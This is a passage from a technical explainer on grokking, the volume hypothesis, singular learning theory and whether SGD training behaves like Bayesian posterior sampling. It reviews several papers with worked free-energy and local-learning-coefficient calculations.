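Even if generalising solutions fill more of parameter space, they could still be hard to reach. If weights with intermediate accuracy took up far less space than either memorising or generalising weights, a network moving at random would rarely pass through them. The memorising solution would then be metastable, meaning the network would stay there for a long time before moving to the larger generalising region. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes grokking this way, with memorising and generalising states in separate free-energy minima.

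Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier. At low loss, the volume doesn't dip at accuracies between those of memorising and generalising solutions. The equilibrium accuracy also appears to change continuously with the loss, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump. They conclude that memorisation isn't metastable and attribute the delay to slow movement where gradients are small, as in a glass that settles gradually. They also note that the earlier theory concerned different networks and data, so both results could be right.

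The map supports a weaker conclusion than this, because it adds together all weights with the same loss and accuracy. Networks with 50% accuracy might be plentiful but lie far from the memorising solution a particular run has reached. For example, they could be damaged versions of the circular algorithm, which are easy to reach only from the generalising side. The passage out of the memorising region can't be larger than the total volume at any accuracy it crosses, but it can be far smaller. A dip in the map would therefore show that there is a barrier, but even without a dip, there could be a bottleneck that loss and accuracy don't capture.

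### An optimiser built from the sampler

If generalising solutions fill more volume and the delay comes from how AdamW moves, a method that explores more widely should avoid the delay. Zhang and colleagues built such a method, called WanD. Its penalty is like the sampler's but depends only on training loss, so it doesn't need the answers to unseen pairs. The penalty drives the network away from losses it has already visited, an added bias directs it towards low loss, and random noise spreads it across weights with similar loss. The noise should bring WanD to high-volume regions at each loss, although WanD doesn't sample from the usual posterior, which favours low losses in fixed proportions.

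On addition, WanD and AdamW both generalised after about 2,000 steps. With WanD, accuracy on the training pairs and unseen pairs rose almost together, while AdamW showed the usual delay between the two. WanD must therefore have shortened the delay mainly by fitting the training pairs later, rather than by generalising sooner. In the comparison with glass, WanD corresponds to cooling the material slowly instead of freezing it and waiting.

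WanD used no weight decay, and the norm of the network's weights grew to about 175. A network evidently doesn't have to shrink its weights to generalise, which is a problem for theories that explain grokking by weight norm alone. WanD is still a prototype that has many settings to tune and becomes unstable near generalisation, and its inventors have tried it only on modular arithmetic. A blend of WanD and AdamW generalised nearly three times as efficiently as AdamW on x² + y, but the proportions of the blend depended on accuracy on the unseen pairs, which an ordinary optimiser doesn't have.

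### Random networks against trained networks on images

Researchers have tested the volume hypothesis more widely on images. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) applied rejection sampling, which they called Guess and Check, to small training sets. They found that the sampled networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks at a similar normalised loss, and argued that the architecture matters more than the optimiser.

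Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce confident outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the network makes no training errors, and SGD practically stops. With these weights and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of these networks changes their confidence but not their classifications. The weight scale therefore greatly affected the results of training without changing the posterior over classifications.

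Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using molecular-dynamics sampling in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. On arithmetic, tabular data, images and language modelling, typical networks with low training loss generally matched or outperformed networks trained in the usual way. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

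*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that the amount of training data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used much larger sets. Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of sizes in between, using networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used Wang-Landau sampling to find the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training set. For their basic network on MNIST, the accuracies in percent were as follows:

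| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

As the number of images rose from 30 to 300, the advantage of training over random sampling shrank in all twelve comparisons, which covered two data sets, three networks and two training methods. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight comparisons and grew in four. At 600 images, training was still ahead by at least 5 percentage points in every comparison.

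The trend also depends on how one measures it. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio to SGD's errors falls from 1.6 to 1.4. With more images, random sampling therefore gets closer to SGD on this task but, in relative terms, further from full-batch gradient descent.

The data-size explanation does fit modular addition. Sixteen binary labels contain 16 bits of information, 600 digit labels contain about 2,000, and the 2,244 training sums modulo 67 contain about 13,600. The sums therefore rule out far more of the weight space. Zhang and colleagues mapped only training sets containing half the addition table. Mapping a much smaller fraction would show whether memorising solutions take up more of the weight space than generalising ones when data are scarce, as the image results suggest.

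Gradient descent departs from the posterior in opposite directions in the image results and in grokking. It finds networks that generalise better than typical random ones on small sets of digits, but far worse during the memorising phase on modular addition.

### Proofs about width and depth

A simpler model allows exact results. Suppose the task is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries, and the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of the same few patterns. A network can represent the table as a product of weight matrices. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about Guess and Check in this setting in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025).

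The first theorem shows that as the matrices grow wider, the networks that fit the measurements become no better at predicting the rest of the table than networks drawn without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured sums carry no information about the unmeasured ones. But earlier work proves that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the table in some of these cases, with two layers and no non-linearity. For such wide networks, the volume hypothesis is false and gradient descent is responsible for generalisation.

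The second theorem is about depth and supports the opposite conclusion. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so if the true table has rank one, the prior already favours it. The probability that a network fits the measurements but generalises badly then falls at least as fast as one over the depth. The proof assumes linear networks and a prior that rescales the product to a fixed size.

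Neither theorem covers a transformer on modular addition. The proof about width treats each column of the table as a network's output for a separate symbol, which resembles the arbitrary symbols in grokking tasks. But in modular addition the same number appears in many pairs, so what a network learns about one pair can affect others. The theorems do show that changing only the network's shape can reverse the answer. Experiments on shape also disagree. Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks improved random sampling, Peleg and Hein found no improvement, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of width at fixed norm. A result from a one-layer transformer of one size is therefore weak evidence about deep language models.

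### The volume around a single network

Researchers can estimate the volume of weight space around one trained network, though nobody can yet map the whole space for a large model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained weights, choose random directions, and measure how far they can move in each before the network's outputs change noticeably. They then estimate the region's volume under the Gaussian distribution of initial weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the chance of drawing an equivalent network at random as one in 10^360,000,000. Their method tends to underestimate volume, because a few rare, very long directions can contain most of it.

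They also trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and "poisoned" some of them by rewarding bad answers on extra images. The poisoned networks fit the ordinary training data but generalised worse than the unpoisoned ones, and they ended with smaller local volumes. Their volumes had been larger for much of training. The order reversed at around step 30,000, when the poisoned networks' losses on ordinary new images and on the extra images also diverged strongly.

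A similar measure gives a different result in grokking runs. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, followed networks learning arithmetic modulo 97 and found that they moved steadily from flat regions, where the weights can change a lot before the loss rises, to sharp ones, where small changes raise it. The local volume shrank as the networks came to generalise.

This need not contradict the maps of Zhang and colleagues, because a local estimate includes only the weights that a straight line can reach from one network without leaving the low-loss region, while a global map includes all low-loss weights. The measured region around each generalising solution could be smaller, but generalising solutions could still fill more space in total if there are enough separate regions or if the regions bend out of the reach of straight lines. Fan and colleagues make this point,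 and caution that in modular arithmetic the volume differences were fairly small and the estimates highly variable. The local learning coefficient is also a local measure, so by itself it isn't enough to determine which kind of solution has the greater total volume.

### How the prior changes the answer

Volumes can only be compared if they are finite. In many networks, some weights have no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank, so they can take any value and the volume is infinite. Every comparison therefore needs a rule for which weight values count and how much. Zhang and colleagues used a box with separate limits for each layer in one set of maps and a sphere of norm 30 in another, while Scherlis and Belrose used a Gaussian.

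These choices select very different networks. With 215,000 weights, a sphere of norm 175, the norm that WanD reached, has about 10^165,000 times the surface area of a sphere of norm 30, so a uniform prior that allows both gives practically no mass to the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues found that generalising solutions dominate at low loss both in the box and on the sphere, and this agreement strengthens their result.

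A Gaussian prior could still change the balance, because it penalises large weights. For example, if each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, a solution of norm 40 has a lower log-density than one of norm 30 by (40² − 30²)/(2 × 0.1²) = 35,000 nats. All the training labels for addition modulo 67 contain only about 9,400 nats. If memorising and generalising solutions typically have different norms, the width of the Gaussian can therefore matter more than all the information in the training labels. Initialisation and weight decay both usually imply a Gaussian prior, and the box maps don't settle whether it would favour memorising or generalising solutions.

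### From volume to probability

Scherlis and Belrose separate the effect of volume from everything else that training does. Let A be the set of generalising weights and B the set of memorising weights, both with low training loss. The odds that training ends in A split exactly into two terms:

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [volume of A / volume of B] + ln [density in A / density in B].

A region's volume here means its probability under the distribution of initial weights. Its density is the probability that the network is in that region at a given point in training, divided by the region's volume. Before the first step, all regions have equal density because the network is still a random draw from the initial distribution. Under the strong Bayesian hypothesis, regions with equal loss also have equal density late in training.

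Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Langevin dynamics would satisfy it only after unrealistically long training, and the uneven noise in SGD distorts the distribution within each region. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that the volume term is larger than the density term at the end of training.

Suppose that in a grokking experiment, generalising solutions have e^1,000 times the volume of memorising ones, and 99 runs in 100 are memorising soon after they fit the data. The left side is then −ln 99, or about −4.6, so the density term must be about −1,004.6, which means training favours memorising weights strongly enough to outweigh the whole advantage in volume. If 99 runs in 100 generalise by the end, the left side is +4.6 and the density term is still about −995.4. A true posterior sample would memorise about once in e^1,000 runs. A process could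 memorise hundreds of orders of magnitude more often than that without any feasible number of runs revealing the difference, so reliable generalisation at the end of training is only weak evidence that the network has become a posterior sample.

A larger volume of generalising solutions helps explain why a network that keeps exploring ends up generalising and stays there, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. It also isn't necessary for good results, since gradient descent on a few hundred digits finds accurate networks that random sampling would almost never find.

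## Does training move towards the region with the lowest free energy?

The local learning coefficient, which replaces curvature as the measure of volume where the loss is flat in some directions, comes from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The theory ranks solutions by free energy. If training resembles sampling, a network that already fits its data should tend to move towards solutions with lower free energy.

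### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of that solution's loss. As ε becomes small,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Suppose there is only one weight, w. If the loss is w², the weights within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the range 100-fold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. For a simple bowl in d dimensions λ is d/2, so twice the LLC is roughly the number of weights that have to be set precisely. At some solutions the law has an extra factor, a power of −ln ε, which matters mainly when two solutions have the same λ.

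The free energy follows from this law. With n training examples, an average loss of L at the solution and a temperature of 1, the posterior mass near the solution is

∫ e^(−n(L + ε)) dV(ε) = e^(−nL) ∫ cλ ε^(λ−1) e^(−nε) dε = c Γ(λ + 1) e^(−nL) n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Taking minus the logarithm and dropping the constant gives

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

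Here L is the average loss per example, so nL is the total loss. The term λ ln n is larger for solutions that occupy less volume. The posterior concentrates on weights whose average loss is within about 1/n of the optimum, and these weights fill a volume of about n^(−λ).

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out λ exactly for several solutions of a tiny network. The network squeezes six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, through two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each number has two weights, which one can picture as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth has length zero, so the network ignores that number. In another, all six form a hexagon. The hexagon lowers the average squared error from 0.0687 to 0.0482, but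 it requires three more weights to be set precisely, which raises λ from 7 to 8.5. Their probability model counts half the squared error as loss, so the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Solution | nL | λ ln n | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Pentagon | 10.3 | 39.9 | 50.2 |
| 300 | Hexagon | 7.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | Pentagon | 68.7 | 53.2 | 121.9 |
| 2,000 | Hexagon | 48.2 | 64.6 | 112.8 |

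With 300 examples, the pentagon has about 240 times the posterior mass of the hexagon, but with 2,000, the hexagon has about 9,400 times the mass of the pentagon. The hexagon's mass becomes the larger of the two at about 1,000 examples, a rough figure because the formula leaves out the constants. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and found the main transition that the theory predicts.

In this formula n is the number of training examples, not training steps, so seeing the posterior switch from pentagon to hexagon requires comparing data sets of different sizes. The data set stays fixed during a grokking run, so the formula gives the same ranking at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000 and can't be used to predict when a network will move from memorising to generalising.

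Once both solutions fit the training data, nL is nearly the same for each, and their free energies differ by about (λ_mem − λ_gen) ln n. The omitted constants can still matter because ln n is small for realistic data sets (about 7 for 1,123 examples). If two bowls have the same λ but one curves ten times as strongly in every direction, its free energy is higher by 2.3λ. A 20% lower λ reduces the ln n term by only about 1.4λ, so a tenfold increase in curvature would more than cancel the reduction.

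### Measured coefficients in grokking runs

Researchers estimate λ by running Langevin dynamics from the trained weights, with an added pull that keeps the weights near their starting point. In the integral above, the average excess loss is λ/n, so multiplying the measured excess by n gives an estimate of λ.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues did this for networks that grok. Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, each squaring its input, and learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, training accuracy hardly changed while accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The estimate uses only the training data, yet it reflected a change that training accuracy didn't show.

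The absolute size of the LLC estimates means little, because estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler settings. Cullen and colleagues therefore compared only estimates made with the same settings. They also measured the total curvature of the loss, which followed the LLC through the grokking transition but began to rise again after accuracy had levelled off, while the LLC kept falling. The omitted constants depend on curvature, so the free energy may not have fallen in this last phase even though the LLC did.

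The decline in the LLC also doesn't show why the network moved. Noise that favours larger volumes could have caused the move, but so could another force, such as weight decay, that happened to lead to a solution with a lower LLC. These runs used both small batches and weight decay.

### Do the formulas rank the generalising solution lower?

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ. They model the memorising solution as one in which the hidden features are still random and only the output weights have learned. If p is the modulus and K the number of hidden neurons, this solution has a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a network that has learned its features, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, on the assumption that its neurons are in no special arrangement. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give

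- between about 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorising solution;
- 80,896 for the generalising solution.

The figure for the generalising solution is about three times the highest figure for the memorising one. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the posterior should favour memorising, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

Cullen and colleagues describe the late formula as a reference value and say that a trained network may fall below it. A network that effectively uses only k distinct neurons would have λ = 79k. It must therefore use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 neurons to get below 27,136, and no more than about 35 to get below 2,783. The higher limit is relevant here. For the pair (a, b), a random neuron computes (u_a + v_b)², where u and v are lists of random numbers. Across the table, 1,024 such functions are almost certainly independent of one another, so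 the memorising formula gives its maximum.

The two formulas also count different weights. The memorising value comes from varying only the output weights, and the generalising value from varying all of them. An upper bound that applies to both makes the comparison fairer. The training set has about 1,123 pairs, and the network has 53 outputs for each, so an exact fit must satisfy about 59,500 equations. At a smooth solution, each equation can add at most 1/2 to λ, which limits the LLC of the training loss to about 29,800. Even fitting the whole table raises the limit to only about 74,400, which is below the late formula's 80,896, so that formula can't give the exact LLC of a network that fits this data.

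The ranking therefore depends on how many neurons the trained network effectively uses, which the formulas don't give. The circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found needs only a few frequencies, which suggests that a small number of neurons could be enough. But Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to width, although all the networks generalised. They infer that a wide network isn't just a small one with spare neurons attached. The generalising solution could still have the lower LLC if the network effectively used less than about a third of its neurons at every width, but the evidence that its LLC is lower comes from the measured curves.

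### Memorising a random table

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) compared the two kinds of solution more directly. Some networks were trained on addition and others on a random table in which the order of the two inputs made no difference. A network can only memorise the random table, since it has no further rule to learn. For addition modulo p, the estimated LLC was close to 8p. For the random table it grew roughly with p², and up to p = 25 it nearly matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset.

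At p = 25 these figures are about 200 for addition and 500 for the random table. With 500 training examples, the difference in free energy is 300 × ln 500, or roughly 1,900. If both solutions fitted the same data equally well, the posterior would favour the one with the lower LLC by a factor of e^1,900, but they fit different data. A network that has memorised half of an addition table might have picked up some of its regularities, which would make its LLC lower than that of a network trained on random answers.

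The figures may also explain why the amount of data matters. Suppose memorising always adds about one unit of λ per example, while addition has a λ of 8p however many examples there are. Addition then has the lower LLC only when the training set has more than 8p examples, which is 424 for p = 53, or 15% of the table. This extrapolates well beyond what Panickssery and Vaintrob measured, since all their training sets contained 80% of the table. But a Bayesian account would predict a threshold of this kind, because the ranking of the two solutions depends on n and not on the number of training steps.

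Their results on width disagree with those of Cullen and colleagues. Their LLC estimates were only slightly higher for larger networks, and at p = 53 the estimates agreed to within about 10%, even though some networks had learned four circular circuits and others seven. The two teams used different architectures and sampler settings, and it isn't clear which difference causes the disagreement. The disagreement matters for the theory because, if wide networks grok because the generalising solution has a low LLC, that LLC should stay low as width increases.

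Panickssery and Vaintrob also followed the estimate during training and found that it closely tracked the loss on unseen pairs. But a network in the middle of training isn't at a minimum, so the estimate has no exact theoretical meaning there and depends more on the sampler's settings. A reader who commented on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* couldn't tell from the LLC curve when generalisation began. The curve began to rise more steeply at about the right time, but the reader thought falling training loss could explain this. This objection is weaker for the later runs by Cullen and colleagues, in which the LLC fell after the networks had fitted their training data.

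### Free energy and the length of the delay

If free energy drives grokking, differences in free energy might predict the delay. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks. He trained 500 networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the slope was as he expected, but the points were widely scattered around the line.

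Eyring's formula gives reason to expect a weak relationship, because it doesn't include the free energy of the destination, and Lakkapragada compared the free energy of the start with that of the destination. He says the next step is to measure the barrier. The sample may also be biased, because the analysis leaves out the 332 networks that hadn't grokked by the end of training, some of which may have had the longest delays.

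In a second test, on 60 networks of the kind Chen and colleagues studied, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. He also mentions an unpublished comparison on a wave-fitting task, in which a wide network meant to memorise had a lower LLC than a simple model built from waves. The two had different architectures, so they weren't competing regions of one weight space, but the result is still a reason not to treat a low LLC by itself as a sign of generalisation.

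### When training moves towards higher coefficients

In the pentagon and hexagon network, the estimated LLC rises during SGD training, whereas the LLC falls during grokking. Chen and colleagues found that the network's training loss stays level for a while, drops suddenly, and then levels off again, and that the estimated LLC jumps up at each drop. Training moves from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss.

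The free-energy formula allows the LLC to rise or fall during training. A solution with a higher LLC can still have lower free energy if its loss is sufficiently lower, and many such reductions in loss are available early in training. After a network has memorised its training set, little loss remains, so solutions differ mainly in λ ln n. Cullen and colleagues measured an LLC that rises as the network fits the data and then falls as it generalises.

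Chen and colleagues distinguish Bayesian transitions, in which the posterior moves to another region as the sample size n grows, from dynamical transitions, in which a network changes during training. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one. If so, sampling theory would predict which solutions training passes through and in what order, but not when.

Their evidence for SGD is mostly that its plateaus correspond to the polygons and that complexity rises as loss falls. Ordinary gradient descent could produce the same order without any sampling, because it reduces the loss regardless of the free energy. The two explanations differ at 300 examples, where the pentagon has lower free energy than the hexagon. Returning from the hexagon to the pentagon would increase the loss, so gradient descent could do it only with noise.

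### How noise moves a network along a flat valley

Noise can also move a network between solutions that fit equally well. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses Langevin dynamics that starts at zero loss and has very weak noise relative to the gradient. One example has two weights, x and y, and in a special case its loss is x⁴y². The loss is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0, so the perfect solutions form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the loss rises as y² from the line y = 0, where λ is 1/2, and as x⁴ from the line x = 0, where λ is 1/4.

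Suppose the network starts on the line y = 0. Noise makes y fluctuate, and the gradient pushes it back. The push is weaker when x is small, so the range of y is proportional to 1/x² and the valley widens towards the crossing. Treating each position x as a small region, we can calculate its free energy as minus the logarithm of the width:

F(x) = −ln(1/x²) + constant = 2 ln x + constant.

The slope of F is 2/x, so the noise produces an average drift of −2/x, which agrees with Larsson's calculation. The loss is zero all along the line and exerts no force in this direction, but the drift still moves the network to the crossing and gets stronger as the network approaches it. After that, the network stays on the line with the lower LLC.

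Larsson extends this to any loss that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The zero-loss set divides into pieces by LLC, and the limiting process moves to pieces with lower and lower LLC. It ends in the piece with the lowest LLC that it can reach along a continuous path of zero loss. If such a path connects the memorising solution to a generalising one, the network could grok without crossing a barrier. In this model, reaching zero loss takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while moving along the zero-loss set takes a number proportional to 1/η². As the learning rate fell, the delay would therefore become much longer than the time to memorise.

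The mathematics has gaps that matter here. Larsson identifies the process that the dynamics should approach but doesn't prove that they approach it. The theory requires equally strong noise in all directions and excludes activation functions with kinks, such as the widely used ReLU. It also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's main theorems concern the loss on all possible data. Larsson lists connecting the two as an open problem. Weight decay adds a separate drift along the zero-loss set, which was the only drift possible in Nanda and colleagues' noiseless run.

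### Where SGD gets stuck

The batch noise of ordinary SGD can vanish in the very directions in which a network would have to move. Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, shows this with two landscapes that have two weights, u and v:

- (u² + v²)²u²;
- (u² + v²)²u⁴.

In each, the loss is zero along the whole line u = 0, and the posterior concentrates at the origin as the amount of data grows. With the factor u², SGD moved along the line towards the origin, as expected from the posterior, but slowed down as it got close. With the factor u⁴, SGD stopped near the line. After 5,000 steps the 1,000 runs were still spread along it, although no barrier separated them from the origin.

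The gradients explain the difference. The first landscape comes from a model whose output is proportional to (u² + v²)u. On the line, changing u changes this output, so random batches push the network off the line, and the slope of the loss then moves it towards the origin. The second model's output is proportional to (u² + v²)u². Its gradient is zero everywhere on the line for every training example, so the batches produce no noise.

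The posterior favours the origin less strongly in the second landscape. With u², λ is 1/2 on the line and 1/3 at the origin. With u⁴, λ is 1/4 in both places, and the posterior favours the origin only through the extra logarithmic factor in the volume law. SGD therefore got stuck in the landscape where the two solutions have almost the same free energy. But Larsson's reasoning implies that evenly spread noise would still have taken the network to the origin, because the loss near the line is about v⁴u⁴, so the valley's width is proportional to 1/v and the drift towards the origin is −1/v. The outcome depends on the kind of noise as well as on the free energy.

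Corlouer's data included random errors in the answers, so batch noise persists at a minimum as long as the gradients of the output don't vanish. Modular addition has no such errors, so the batch noise fades in every direction as the fit improves. A large network may also have many more ways out of a flat region than these two-weight models, but the models do show that SGD can fail to reach the lowest free energy even when nothing blocks its path.

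### A posterior corrected for what SGD can reach

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) try to build this restricted movement into the theory. They find that late in training, network weights spread more slowly than in a random walk, as a particle does in a porous material. They describe the distance the weights move in time t as t^(d_s/2λ), where λ is the LLC and d_s measures how quickly SGD spreads into the volume available to it.

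From this they derive a long-run distribution for SGD within a region:

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

D acts as a local temperature, and ξ is the distance over which the theory averages out small-scale motion. Raising p to the power nD, where n is the number of training examples, recovers the Bayesian likelihood. SGD and the posterior would then differ predictably, depending on the LLC and on how freely the weights can move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker think this explains the correlation that Mingard and colleagues measured.

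The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, the same rate of diffusion in every direction, and an LLC that is roughly constant within the region. It also assumes that a steady state exists, although the paper acknowledges that label noise could keep SGD moving indefinitely.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the distribution by training many identical networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and used Langevin sampling to estimate each cluster's share of the posterior. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. After the correction, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) of 0.009. But they chose ξ to make the theoretical distribution fit the observed one, so the close agreement is partly a result of fitting.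 They used a ξ of 0.5, which gives regions with a higher LLC a higher effective temperature. A value above 1 would have reversed the correction by giving those regions a lower effective temperature.

In a small language model that had already finished training, the distance the weights moved grew with the 0.33 power of time. Training 100 times as long would therefore take them about 4.6 times as far, compared with ten times for ordinary random motion. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the exponent was 0.004, so 100 times as much training would increase the distance by only about 2%. At that pace, a network would take an extremely long time to explore distant solutions.

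The experiments Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe don't include grokking, and their theory doesn't cover the transition from memorising to generalising. The theory requires a nearly constant LLC, which they expect only away from phase transitions. But in the networks of Cullen and colleagues, the LLC was falling as the networks generalised. The corrected posterior could describe how SGD spreads out within the memorising region or within the generalising one, but the rate at which networks cross from one to the other would have to be calculated separately.

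## Is memorisation a metastable state that noise escapes?

If memorisation is a metastable state, it resembles water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough crystal forms by chance. Training would then be a sampler that hasn't yet reached equilibrium. This explanation of the delay before generalisation fits the Bayesian sampling hypothesis better than any other. It also makes testable predictions about noise, because a network can't escape a metastable state without it.

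### New wells in the posterior

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated the posterior for small networks trained with Langevin dynamics. In their first model, the right answer depends only on the input's position along one direction in a 150-dimensional space. It is a linear function of that position plus a smaller cubic correction. They tracked the overlap between each hidden neuron's weights and this direction.

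With little data, the posterior over the overlap has a single peak at zero, so its negative logarithm has a single well there. With enough data, new wells appear near +1 and −1, and some neurons line up with the useful direction. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) describes the same change through the covariance of the weights, which starts equal in all directions and then gains an extra term along the useful one. Physicists call a transition first-order when the favoured state jumps between separate wells instead of moving gradually.

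The second model is addition modulo a prime P. Here the calculation splits into separate problems, one for each frequency of the circular algorithm. Let Φ be the squared strength of a neuron's weights at one frequency, taken to be equal for both inputs. The negative log posterior is then P × s(Φ), with

s(Φ) = Φ − vΦ² + (γ/3)Φ³.

The first term comes from weight decay. The second favours neurons that help reduce the remaining error. The third is an extra penalty that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the mathematics simple. The number v grows as training noise falls and shrinks as the network learns the task.

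At Φ = 0 the slope of s is 1 for every v, so there is always a well at zero. A second well appears when v reaches √γ, and it becomes as deep as the first when v reaches 2√(γ/3), about 15% higher. Beyond that point the posterior favours neurons that have learned the frequency. A neuron that starts at zero still has to cross a barrier to reach the second well, however strongly the posterior favours it.

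The transition is gradual. As neurons move into the new well, the remaining error falls, which lowers v and removes the pressure on other neurons to move. The two wells therefore stay equally deep over a range of noise levels, while a growing share of neurons is in the new one. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in a vapour. In their calculation for P = 401, this mixed phase runs from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% over that range.

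These equilibrium results show the error falling as the noise is varied between networks, not as one network trains, and the theory gives no escape times. The calculation also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible data, which removes the difference between training error and test error. The well at zero therefore contains neurons without the useful feature, but the formula doesn't show that a network of such neurons would memorise. Rubin and colleagues report separate experiments in which the same features also form on finite data sets, where training and test error do differ.

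### How much data the transition needs

In the cubic model, the transition depends on a single combination of settings,

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of training examples, d the input dimension, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise variance, and σ_a² a constant that sets the size of the output weights. For the cubic correction they used, the new wells become as deep as the old one at u ≈ 30.2. Solving for n gives the amount of data the network needs:

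n = σ² √(30.2 dN/σ_a²).

With their settings (N = 700, d = 150, σ_a² = 8/700) and σ² = 0.18, the formula gives almost exactly 3,000 examples. They trained 200 networks to equilibrium on 3,000 examples each at various noise levels, and the networks began to learn the cubic part at about σ² = 0.18, as the formula predicts.

An infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples, because its prior treats all cubic functions of the 150 inputs alike, and there are more than half a million independent ones. The finite network finds the right direction from the easy linear part. Neurons that point along it can then also produce the cubic function of the same direction, so the network doesn't have to search through the other cubic functions. In this case, a Gaussian process would badly misestimate the finite network's Bayesian posterior. Göring and colleagues likewise derive an abrupt transition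 at finite width from the posterior of two-layer networks.

The formula also gives a Bayesian reason why too little data should prevent grokking, since below the threshold the useful features aren't favoured even in the long run. It doesn't explain why one network with enough data generalises after a thousand steps and another after a million.

That requires a theory of how the weights change over time. *Mean field sequence*, an online introduction to this kind of calculation, identifies dynamical mean-field theory as the version for SGD, and adds that Bayesian and gradient-based experiments often find similar structures. Lin (2026), in *Progress Report*, describes a project that worked through Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium analysis of modular arithmetic and then carried out a new dynamical one. The project set out to explain an earlier finding about the empirical neural tangent kernel,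 a matrix that describes how a weight change made for one example affects the outputs on others. In a network trained on modular arithmetic, the main directions of this matrix line up with the frequencies the network uses. Lin's team wanted to know whether these directions rotate into place during learning, which an equilibrium theory can't show because it describes only the end state.

### The Arrhenius law

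A law much like Eyring's formula follows directly from Langevin dynamics. Imagine many copies of a network with a single weight w, all in a well whose bottom is at w₀. To leave, a copy has to get over a peak at w₁. As in the earlier derivation of the equilibrium distribution, the gradient produces a flow of −pC′ and the noise a flow of −Tp′. These cancel at equilibrium. During escape they don't quite cancel, and a small steady flow J leaks over the peak:

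J = −pC′ − Tp′ = −T e^(−C/T) × d/dw [p e^(C/T)].

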